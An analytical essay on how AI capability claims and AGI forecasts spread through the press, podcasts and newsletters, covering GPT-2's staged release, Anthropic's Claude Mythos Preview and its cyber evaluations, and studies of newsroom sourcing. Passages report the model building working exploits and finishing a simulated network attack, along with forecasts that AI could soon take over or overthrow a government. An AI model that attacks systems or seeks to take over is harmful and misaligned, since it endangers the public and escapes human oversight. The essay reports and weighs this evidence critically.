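OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019) introduced GPT-2 and announced that the company would release only a much smaller version because it was worried about malicious uses such as fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI was unusually open about the samples it published. It disclosed in a footnote that it had chosen them by hand, and it said that GPT-2 produced reasonable samples about half the time on familiar topics and could do badly on technical ones. It also labeled the samples with the number of tries they had taken, which was ten for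 the best-known one, a news story about English-speaking unicorns.

OpenAI also called the decision an experiment, wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. This uncertainty had largely disappeared by the time most people heard of GPT-2. Reporters at *Wired* and the *Guardian*, among others, had tried the model before the announcement. *Wired* called it "too dangerous to make public" in its headline, and the *Guardian* reported in its own that it might be too dangerous to release.

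Many researchers were annoyed. Anima Anandkumar, then at Nvidia and the California Institute of Technology, accused OpenAI of spreading fear while making it harder for others to reproduce the work. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University argued in a blog post titled "OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues" that GPT-2 was a fairly ordinary advance. Some also objected that reporters had seen the full model before independent researchers had.

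OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. In August it planned to publish the full model within a few months unless its partners' findings or evidence of misuse persuaded it not to. Two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own copy of it that month, using about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing. OpenAI published the original model in November, nine months after the announcement, and reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. According to *MIT Technology Review*, OpenAI judged both the staged release and the research partnerships worth repeating.

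Later evidence mostly supports the critics on GPT-2 itself. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people rated the full model's writing 6.91 out of 10 for credibility and the half-size version's 6.72, so holding back the largest model probably prevented little harm. But OpenAI was right about the general direction, as cheap AI-written spam and fake articles became common a few years later, with better models.

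### Claude Mythos Preview

Dario Amodei and Jack Clark helped write the GPT-2 announcement and later co-founded Anthropic, which made a similar decision on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic didn't plan to make the model generally available, but gave access to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so they could find and fix flaws before others built similar models.

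The technical evidence was much more detailed than OpenAI's had been, but outsiders could check only a small part of it. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explained in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that over 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. They acknowledged that withholding the details made some of their claims "difficult to verify".

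As a partial remedy, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, short codes calculated from each secret report. Nobody can work out the report from its hash, but once Anthropic publishes the report, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed. A match proves that Anthropic had written the report by April, not that the flaw is serious, which other people can judge only after reading about it.

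Carlini and colleagues also reported that Mythos turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working attacks 181 times, while the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. One of the showcase results, a 27-year-old flaw that let anyone crash computers running the OpenBSD operating system, came from a search of a thousand runs that cost just under $20,000. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but the researchers pointed out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

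A headline about a $50 hack would therefore have been misleading. But a thousand failures for every success would not have made the result unimportant either. Attackers can run the same search, and a crashed computer tells them when it has worked. (The search also produced several dozen other findings.)

The claim about *thousands* of serious flaws was extrapolated from 198 reports. Security contractors reviewed those reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. Carlini and colleagues qualified the claim about the rest with "if these results hold". They might not hold, because the company sent the flaws it considered most severe for human review first, so the 198 were probably not a random sample.

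The developer Simon Willison, who doesn't work for Anthropic, was persuaded on the first day and titled his piece *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026).

Outsiders also had results from a government test, which they never had for GPT-2 in 2019. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the result showed that Mythos could complete the attack but gave only a rough idea of how often. The network had no active defenders, so the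 institute couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended one. The Decoder reported that a newer version of Mythos succeeded in six of ten attempts when the institute tested it.

### The official response

Officials acted before most of this evidence was public. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell warned the heads of large banks about Mythos on 7 April, the day of the announcement. Anonymous sources described the meeting, and Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) added that White House adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed it on Fox News.

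The Federal Reserve had to warn banks about Anthropic's Mythos model without being able to test it. *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026) reports that the Fed lacked access for at least three months after the meeting, while some of the institutions with access were already fixing flaws. The warning may have been sensible, since telling banks to check their defences does little harm compared with a successful attack. But a newspaper reader could easily have mistaken the meeting for independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims.

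In Congress, Mythos drew more attention to AI but didn't bring the two sides much closer. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who called progress "exponential" and still wanted federal law to override state rules on AI. Senator Mark Warner doubted that every company would have been as responsible as Anthropic, and thought overriding state laws made sense only with strong federal safeguards. Senator Josh Hawley promoted a testing bill he had already introduced. The News International's *'It's scary': US congressman reacts to Anthropic's powerful AI model* (2026) reported that Representative Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, called Mythos "scary" after a private demonstration.

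Mythos sped up the White House's existing work on AI policy. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) describes an executive order of 2 June that invites companies to give the government up to 30 days' access to new models before release. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had objected to an earlier draft that allowed 90 days.

Another draft had apparently been even stricter. In October, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal asked the administration to explain how a compulsory review had become voluntary. According to 李丹's *共和党斥AI危险论* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the senators wrote that the government had planned a 60-day evaluation with the power to block dangerous models. Citing press reports, they wrote that executives from several companies, including Anthropic, had objected. If so,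 Anthropic helped weaken a policy that its own warning had sped up.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order doesn't define which models it covers, provides no new money, and leaves gaps if large developers decline to take part. The government soon intervened much more directly. On 12 June, days after Anthropic released the successor models Mythos 5 and Fable 5, it ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals' access to them. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic complied by shutting off both models for every customer. The government lifted the restrictions about three weeks later, according to DW.

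### Was Mythos overhyped?

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks and estimated that Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model exploits flaws. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some sceptics had said the two models were about equally good, partly because they were looking at tests of an earlier version of Mythos and benchmarks where both models scored close to the maximum.

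Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos was much better at *finding* flaws. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if as much had been spent on them. Mythos found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, and curl's lead developer saw no evidence that Mythos was better than earlier tools.

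In November, VulnCheck, a company that sells information about security flaws, published a harsher assessment. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record, of which Anthropic had marked only 217 as fixed. The trade press reported this, and Poireault (2026) put the contrast in a headline, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

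But 217 understates the number of flaws fixed because of Mythos. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), which compared VulnCheck's count with Anthropic's own figures, explains that the public record covers only flaws that Anthropic itself reports to open-source projects, not those that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own software. Pancake's *Myths in R2Land* (2026) notes that one Firefox release alone contained 271 fixes for flaws found with Mythos.

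VulnCheck also doubted Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its checked findings were genuine, and reported that curl's developers had refused to accept 19 of 34 published reports as vulnerabilities. By contrast, pancake, who maintains the code-analysis program radare2 as a hobby, saw no false positives among the 372 reports sent by Anthropic's scanner. The reports arrived after pancake had fixed everything that OpenAI's rival service had found, which is some evidence that Mythos finds flaws other models miss, though pancake also credited the software Anthropic had built around it. The reports left one person with 372 flaws to deal with under radare2's policy of fixing any known flaw within 24 hours.

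## How do podcasts, newsletters and essays carry insiders' beliefs?

Many journalists and officials first came across the idea that AGI might be only a few years away in a long interview or essay, often from a host or writer they already trusted. These formats let insiders explain the reasoning behind their forecasts. Sometimes the path from insider to audience is documented because a host names a guest or a writer names a source. In other cases, the only clues are timing, mutual friends and shared mistakes.

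### *Situational Awareness*

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people, until the company fired him in April 2024. On 4 June he published *Situational Awareness*, about 165 pages of essays in which he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". On the same day Dwarkesh Patel, whose podcast has a large following among AI researchers, released an interview with him lasting more than four hours. That September Ivanka Trump, whose father would win the presidency again in November, recommended the essays on X.

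Aschenbrenner disclosed that his essays relied on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip", meaning talk among people in San Francisco, though many readers probably took them for a leak from inside OpenAI. His main argument extended public trends in computing power and algorithms. That may be a good way to forecast, but an outsider could have done it too, so his former job at OpenAI added less evidence than it seemed to. He also told Patel that he was starting an investment firm, which stood to gain if he was right.

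A four-hour interview gives a guest more time than a news story does to define terms, give odds and answer the obvious objections, and it gives listeners a chance to notice weak answers. Listeners also come to feel that they know the host. Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described this one-sided intimacy among television audiences in 1956, and hours of conversation through headphones presumably strengthen it. Patel introduced Aschenbrenner as a friend, which gave regular listeners a reason to trust Aschenbrenner, but also a reason to expect gentler questions than a stranger would have asked.

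A small audience can still matter. If Lazarsfeld and Katz were right that ideas pass through opinion leaders, one adviser who briefs a minister may have more influence than 100,000 casual listeners.

A news reporter would normally look for somebody who disagrees, but a podcast host or newsletter writer doesn't have to. Some insiders write their own newsletters. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, writes *Import AI*, and in issue 473, from September 2026, he summarised a plan from the think tank RAND for keeping America's options open on the way to superintelligence (Clark, 2026). RAND compared seven strategies, from a global moratorium to acceleration. Under a separate heading, Clark then argued that the US needs to spend a lot of money on preparing, and compared its current policy to a driver who keeps upgrading the engine and spends nothing on seatbelts or brakes. Readers could easily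 tell RAND's views from Clark's, but they were less likely to notice that an Anthropic co-founder had chosen which think-tank paper they would hear about.

### Klein, Buchanan and Roose

On 4 March 2025 Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* released a conversation with Ben Buchanan, President Biden's former adviser on AI. Klein opened by saying that "person after person" from the labs and from government had been telling him AGI was about to arrive. They had once expected it in five to 15 years but now expected it in two or three, and Klein thought they were right.

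The episode's title and blurb stated the claim more firmly than Buchanan or Klein did. Buchanan, who doesn't much like the term AGI, was one former official giving a forecast, but the episode was titled "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". The blurb, as reproduced on the podcast directory page Metacast's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025), opens by saying that AGI "is arriving in just a couple of years" and attributes this to other people only in the next sentence. Anyone who read just the title and the first line would have taken the belief Klein reported as a fact. Even critics of the industry repeated the title. The AI Now Institute, a research group that thinks AGI talk gives governments an excuse for inaction, cited the episode in arguing that Washington had become the labs' "chief enabler".

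Ten days later Klein's colleague Kevin Roose published a column on the same theme. Roose expected one or more companies to *claim*, probably in 2026 or 2027, that they had built AGI, meaning a general-purpose system that can do almost all cognitive tasks a human can. He acknowledged that he could be off by a decade. Oman Observer ran a syndicated copy of the column under the headline *AI will soon be smarter than humans*, which left out both the word "claim" and the doubt.

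Roose was open about his sources, quoting Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI the year before, told him that short timelines had become "a near-consensus". Roose also addressed the objection that executives profit from hype, arguing that there were enough credible independent voices even without everyone who has a stake. He named Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ben Buchanan.

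Buchanan was Klein's guest and then one of Roose's independent experts. According to Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, written by a former employee of Klein's, Buchanan had been trying to convince journalists, policymakers and anybody else who would listen. There is nothing improper in that, but a person who read all three pieces that month could easily have taken them for three separate warnings, when Buchanan was behind part of each.

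The *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *Q&A* (2025), an interview with the critic Max Read, lists two more writers who took a similar line at about that time, Casey Newton, who hosts a podcast with Roose, and the *New Yorker*'s Joshua Rothman. Read objected that such journalists were adopting the industry's own way of talking. Marcus, in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, complained that Klein had spoken "with too much certainty", but agreed that AGI would matter a great deal when it came.

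Besides what people told him, Roose cited scores on a hard mathematics competition, where OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored 9% and o1, released several months later, had scored 74%. A sceptical reader could look those scores up, and any interest Altman has in them doesn't make them less true.

### How much do ten reports prove?

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI is near. The odds are then 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. Now an insider says that AGI is near, and the reader judges that an insider would be twice as likely to say this if it were true as if it were false. The report should double the odds. After *n* independent reports of this kind,

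odds = ¼ × 2ⁿ and probability = odds / (1 + odds)

Ten independent reports multiply the odds by 1,024, to 256 to 1, a probability of 99.6%. If all ten repeat one person, the odds only double, to 1 to 2, a probability of 33%.

| Separate sources behind ten reports | Justified belief |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 5 | 89% |
| 10 | 99.6% |

A reader who mistakes the top row for the bottom row becomes nearly certain on very little evidence. An availability cascade can develop this way even when each person is being fairly sensible.

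The same mistake can equally favour sceptics. If each report that AI has stalled halves the odds, ten independent reports would take the reader from 20% to about 0.02%, but ten articles about one study justify a fall only to 11%. The MIT report on failed AI pilots was a single study, no matter how many newspapers ran its 95% figure.

Klein didn't say how many people had come to him or who most of them were. The episode's description mentions people who work at AI labs, researchers who follow their work, and former White House officials. Those groups overlap in what they know. Researchers who follow a lab's work learn about it from the lab, and officials also get much of their information about unreleased models from the labs. If ten people had come to Klein and all ultimately relied on what one lab had seen, the first row of the table would apply.

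Several insiders do count for more than one when they have separate evidence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train their own models and keep many of their results from each other. If staff at all three saw their newest systems improve unexpectedly fast, that would be rather like three laboratories getting the same experimental result, and on the numbers above it would justify 67%. Klein's sources did say they were relying partly on what they saw at work.

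But the insiders saw recent improvement, and predicting AGI within three years requires a further inference. Three labs can independently confirm that their models have got much better at mathematics and programming. If they all assume that the same methods will soon work for every other kind of job, they could all be wrong for the same reason, and asking a fourth lab wouldn't help much.

Klein also heard from a selected group. A researcher who thinks AGI is imminent has far more reason to contact a famous columnist than one who thinks it is 30 years away. If hundreds of people at the labs could have called, Klein might have received a dozen urgent calls whether or not AGI was near. Each call should then raise the odds that AGI is near by much less than a factor of two. Klein could have learned more by calling 20 researchers chosen at random.

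### AI 2027 and the vice president

The best-documented chain of all belongs to *AI 2027*, the scenario about an AI company that automates its own research. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a blog post imagining the next five years of AI. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* tells it, the post held up so well that OpenAI hired him a year later, and while he worked there he couldn't speculate as freely in public. He left in 2024, in a split that the *New York Times* covered, and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel. (Scott Alexander, who writes *Astral Codex Ten*, is one of the scenario's co-authors, so the newsletter was introducing its own author's work.)

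Kokotajlo and Alexander talked to Patel for more than two and a half hours, and the interview came out on 3 April 2025, the same day as the scenario. A few weeks later, Kokotajlo and colleagues counted almost a million visitors to the website and 166,000 views of the interview, though most visitors presumably didn't finish the 71-page report. The team also appeared on shows with very different audiences, including the *Times*'s *Hard Fork*, Glenn Beck's conservative talk show and the national security podcast *Lawfare*. They gave talks at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI, where Kokotajlo used to work. A charity later made a half-hour video about the scenario and then released the soundtrack as a podcast episode.

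On 15 May the *Times* columnist Ross Douthat released an interview with Kokotajlo. Six days later he released one with Vice President JD Vance, recorded in Rome after Pope Leo XIV's inauguration. AI was one of many subjects; the summary in Metacast's *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025) lists it after immigration, trade and industrial policy. Vance said he had read the paper by Douthat's earlier guest but hadn't listened to the episode. He didn't name the paper, but it was almost certainly *AI 2027*, which the guest had come on to discuss. How it reached Vance is not on record.

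Vance read *AI 2027* but was not persuaded of its remedies. When Douthat asked whether the US could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. He was fairly relaxed about jobs, and recalled that cash machines had not put an end to bank tellers. The fact that he read the scenario is therefore evidence of its reach, but very little evidence of what he thinks.

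As the AI 2027 scenario spread, people repeated its date without the conditions attached to it. Its authors' median forecasts were later than 2027, partly because a scenario built from the most likely events leaves out disruptions that are unlikely individually but likely collectively. For example, if a market crash that delays AI, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each had an independent 30% chance of happening, the scenario would include none of them, but the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

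Readers who missed this would have found it hard to understand why the forecast later changed. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner reported that the group had moved its forecast back, under the headline "AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The article did explain that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the authors had always expected a later date, but the headline gave the impression that one man had postponed a scheduled event.

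Chinese coverage also changed the scenario. Within a day, two mainstream platforms, Sina Finance and The Paper, carried an article whose timeline left out everything about China, although the race between America and China drives much of the plot. Several Chinese articles and posts also said the report was 76 pages long, when it has 71. The writers were probably copying from each other, since they are unlikely to have made the same mistake independently. Shared errors like this are one of the few ways an outsider can tell that several reports have a single source.

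Newsletters also spread doubts about AI's impact. In August 2025, Wallace-Wells (2025) told *Times* subscribers in *We're already living in the post-A.I. future* that AI "probably won't remake" the world, in the words of the newsletter's summary line. Five months earlier, Klein and Roose had told readers of the same newspaper almost the opposite.

### From "could" to "will"

On 28 May 2025 Axios published an interview in which Dario Amodei warned that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen, who run Axios and wrote the piece, headlined it "A white-collar bloodbath". Axios writes short bullet points for busy executives and officials, which are quick to read and give others a phrase to repeat, though they lack the length that helps a podcast persuade. A CNN column that dismissed the warning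 as hype used "white-collar bloodbath" in its own headline.

A reader who saw the forecast on Axios, CNN and a dozen other places was still seeing one man's opinion. He had better information than most about what AI would be able to do, but no special knowledge of how quickly employers would act on it, and economists have tended to be more cautious about that. The five years he gave run until 2030, so the lack of a large effect on employment so far doesn't refute him.

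In February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs a start-up that makes AI writing software, published *Something Big Is Happening*, an essay for friends and relatives outside the industry. He compared the moment to February 2020, when only a few people were worried about a virus. Shumer had never worked at a frontier lab. He was a go-between, and his essay illustrates Katz's point that go-betweens select and interpret. In his version, Amodei had predicted that AI *will* eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Shumer also reported METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 without mentioning that it was for a 50% success rate, as Gary Marcus soon pointed out.

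The essay did include evidence from Shumer's own heavy use of AI rather than from Amodei. He described telling the latest models in plain English what software he wanted, leaving them alone for hours and coming back to a finished product. Many programmers were having similar experiences, but this was one person's account, and he didn't say how often the models failed. Readers who knew his history had another reason to be cautious, because in 2024 he had announced a model called Reflection 70B with benchmark scores that outside testers couldn't reproduce. He later apologised.

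Newspapers quoted very large view counts for the essay. Those counts came from X, which records a view when a post appears on someone's screen, so they are a poor measure of how many people read the essay's several thousand words.

### The executives' essays of July 2026

By the summer of 2026 lab leaders were writing for Washington directly. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* summed up a fortnight of essays and open letters:

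| Date | Author | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 14 July | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | An industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, which would test models before release |
| 24 July | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Support for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because they help defenders |
| 27 July | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Mandatory safety tests, and tighter controls on the chips and techniques that help China |
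| 28 July | Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | "Personal superintelligence" for everybody, as a safeguard against concentrated power |
| 28 July | Employees of frontier labs | International tools for slowing AI development if it begins to escape human control |

The quarrel was about who should control very powerful AI. The participants hardly disputed that it was coming soon, and an official who followed only this exchange could have thought that question was settled. This resembles Bennett's indexing, with companies in place of politicians, and the companies' disagreements tended to follow their interests. Huang's company sells chips to anybody who trains a model, open or closed, while Amodei's sells access to closed models that compete with free Chinese ones.

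Few people outside the industry can have read all of this. Axios gave each entry a label of two or three words, such as "Gate the danger" for Amodei and "Spread access" for Zuckerberg. The text below the label noted that Amodei stopped short of supporting a blanket ban on open models, but a reader in a hurry might well assume the opposite. Sam Altman was meanwhile seeing officials in person, and his main subject was Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released. (Amodei published another essay in September.)

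Barkett studied 2024 essays by two chief executives, Altman and Amodei, and identified four moves they share. Both men say they are not prophets but prophesy anyway, treat AGI as the natural next step in history, acknowledge real risks within an optimistic story, and imply that their own companies are indispensable without describing them as businesses. Amodei's essay is about 10,000 words long, compared with about 1,000 for Altman's, and has many more qualifications.

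Barkett argues that the authority comes from the author's position, so the same words from an anonymous blogger would carry no weight as a vision of the future. That seems right for the general public, but specialists can be more open-minded. The pseudonymous titotal's explanation of what was wrong with LEAP's 23% figure held up without a known name or employer behind it.

### Patel changes his mind

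METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. On 10 November, the AI Futures Project used it to bring its forecasts forward. On 13 November, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. Earlier in the year, he would have said this was at least most of a decade away.

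Patel's change of mind is better evidence than a long-standing believer repeating the same view, because someone who has publicly said "not yet" is much less likely to say "soon" if it isn't true. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he recalled arguing for a year and a half that models' inability to learn on the job was holding them back.

Patel thanked Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for working with him on significant parts of the research and writing. So two of the month's best-known forecasts shared a contributor as well as a major source.

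They didn't share all their evidence. Patel cited an OpenAI post reporting that the tenth of the company's researchers who used AI most had increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000 over one summer. According to an Anthropic post, Claude was leading more than 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. These are the companies' own figures, and the first measures how much AI the researchers used, not how much it helped.

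Patel put more weight on mathematics, where outsiders can check the results. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that there was little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or finding new fields of enquiry. Patel replied that this matters less in AI research than in mathematics, because a lab mainly wants to know whether a new recipe trains a better model, and AI already excels at work like testing thousands of candidate recipes. If he is right, the mathematical results are separate evidence about AI research, but they are much weaker evidence if choosing which recipes to try takes the judgement Ord has in mind.

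Other writers passed the news on within days:

| Date | Publication | Link to METR's report |
|---|---|---|
| 10 November | AI Futures Project | Documented: its main new evidence |
| 12 November | 凤凰网, a Chinese news site | Documented: covers METR and the AI Futures Project |
| 13 November | Patel's essay | Documented: cites METR first, then other evidence |
| 18 November | Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter | Documented: a round-up of reactions to METR |
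| 19 November | Defense One, a news site on the US military | Inferred from timing and subject |

The Chinese article was more careful than its 2025 predecessor, though the same technology writers, 新智元, produced both. It kept the uncertainty in the estimates despite being two steps removed from its source. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) opens with Kokotajlo's fear, sadness and anger at the new forecast, but then reports that METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up had a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and that other assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. It also reports that METR introduced its estimate of AI's share, about 80% of the speed-up, with the words "We guess".

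The Defense One headline of *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) announced that experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year. Patel had called next year plausible in an essay six days earlier. His essay may have influenced the headline, but this is unconfirmed, and the timing fits the AI Futures Project's update and three lectures Paul Christiano had given that month just as well.

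Christiano's warning is easier to trace. He gave the lectures, then went on Patel's podcast, and Mowshowitz (2026) condensed the conversation for subscribers in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Mowshowitz marked direct quotations, kept his own comments separate and urged people to listen to the original, but the claim still changed a little. Patel summarized Christiano as seeing a one-in-three chance, without any slowdown, of superintelligence *powerful enough* to overthrow the government within a year. In his subtitle, Mowshowitz wrote of a "meaningful risk of AI taking over" within six to 12 months. An AI that could overthrow a government might not try, so applying the one-in-three figure to the subtitle would overstate Christiano's claim.

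Mowshowitz was also impatient with people who had only recently changed their minds. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he asked why anyone had needed three people from METR to convince them of what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own pace. He thought most of these people should have changed their minds months earlier, and that some people were now overreacting. He put the chance of an AI that could take over AI research in 2027 at not far below 50%.

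Before writing *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, then grew uncomfortable with how far people were taking them. METR had studied how AI speeds up AI research at one company. The AI Futures Project then gave a 35–65% chance that AI would match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027. People with long timelines mostly doubt the step from faster AI research to such broad ability, because they think progress in other fields will have to wait for data that is slow to collect. METR's report contains no evidence about that step, so even the first doubling of the odds is in doubt on this question.

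Patel did seek out disagreement. He answered readers' objections in a recorded discussion, although Max Farrens, who put them to him, was his own general manager and had helped write the essay. Then, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he brought Kokotajlo together with Ege Erdil, a more sceptical forecaster. Patel had expected a debate and was surprised by how much they agreed. Erdil saw around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Both thought even 20% was high enough to demand a serious plan. But Kokotajlo expected superintelligence the following year, while Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

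## Do newsrooms trust AI insiders too much or too little?

Critics who say reporters repeat the labs' advertising are partly right, and so are those who say reporters are dismissing the most important story of their careers. Newsrooms depend heavily on AI companies for stories and quotations, and they have often been too willing to repeat product claims and dates. But their coverage is often cautious in tone, and in the year before ChatGPT it gave readers little idea of how fast AI was about to improve.

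### Whom reporters quote

The usual baseline is *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 study by Brennen and Nielsen for the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford University. It examined eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about an industry product, announcement or initiative. About 33% of the sources came from industry, roughly twice the share from academia. These figures measure what prompted the stories and whom reporters used as sources, not whether the stories were accurate.

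The meaning of the 33% figure changed when the Reuters Institute publicised it. The institute's press release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, said that a third of articles relied on industry sources. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* gives the figure as a third of all sources, which is consistent with the 17% for academics in the institute's follow-up study, *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* For example, an article that quotes one executive and three professors uses an industry source, but only a quarter of its sources come from industry.

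*Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) found that 67% of the people quoted in a sample of *New York Times* articles from January to March 2024 worked in commercial technology. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) studied 208 articles published in the *Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022, and found that 155 of them, or 75%, quoted at least one person from a company. It is hard to tell from these figures whether reporters' dependence on the industry has grown, because one is a share of people quoted, the other is a share of articles, and they cover different sets of newspapers.

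Barakat also noticed that the *Times* called people from the industry "AI experts" but called a UC Berkeley professor an "outside expert". Company staff often know more about what a new model can do, but journalists have much less reason to treat them as the natural experts on how it will affect schools or jobs.

A few executives get most of the news coverage of AI leaders. Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026) covers 12,000 articles published in 2025 by 500 outlets in 37 markets. Carma, which sells media monitoring, found that Sam Altman had 33% of the coverage of AI leaders, Elon Musk 27% and Dario Amodei 4%. Musk said in 2024 that AGI would arrive the next year, and being wrong doesn't seem to have reduced his coverage much.

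*AI hype in journalism*, Dodds and colleagues' editorial for a special issue of *Digital Journalism*, says that reporters covering automation used to rely on officials and administrators, but turned to technology executives once the subject became "AI". Bennett's indexing hypothesis would predict this shift if reporters now look to the labs to judge which opinions are respectable.

### The tone of the coverage

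Reporters can quote executives without believing them. Nielsen cites a review of 30 studies that found AI coverage was mostly positive and had an economic slant, but most of that research predates the boom in generative AI.

Vicsek and colleagues had three trained graduate students code whether each article put more weight on AI's benefits or its costs. The answer depended heavily on who was in the article:

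| People quoted | Articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The quotations probably don't explain the whole difference. Reporters choose sources to suit the story, calling a product's makers if they want to write about its promise and its critics if they want to write about its bias. Some journalists also supplied the criticism themselves. Among articles that quoted only people with a stake, 38% of those in the *Times* still stressed costs, compared with 7% in the *Journal*.

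Disappointment was more common than hype in all this coverage. The terms AGI and superintelligence hardly appeared, and when they did, somebody was usually criticising them. In 2022 the *Journal* reported researchers' view that it was time to "reset expectations", and ChatGPT came out that November.

Reporters underestimated AI progress, but so did the experts and superforecasters in that summer's forecasting tournament. Many of the articles may also have been accurate. The *Times*, for example, was right that IBM's Watson had fallen far short of the company's promises. But 90% of the articles focused on the present. Even accurate coverage can leave readers badly prepared if it is mainly about the faults of today's systems, because it gives them little reason to expect much better ones soon.

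Later studies don't find simple cheerleading either. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes an analysis of the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. João Magalhães and Rik Smit found less hype than critics often assume, but they also found that the newspapers treated AI's arrival as inevitable and only its effects as uncertain. Magalhães thinks this served the big technology companies, and that the newspapers should have given more space to people calling for "radical resistance". His criticism is mainly about which political views the newspapers covered, and it could be justified even if every forecast they printed came true.

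The largest of these studies of tone, *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026), covers 8,924 articles about AI published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. It used two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to identify the moral of each story and rate its tone. North American stories more often had cautionary morals about risk, greed or bias. About 33% of the North American stories were negative in tone, compared with 13–15% elsewhere.

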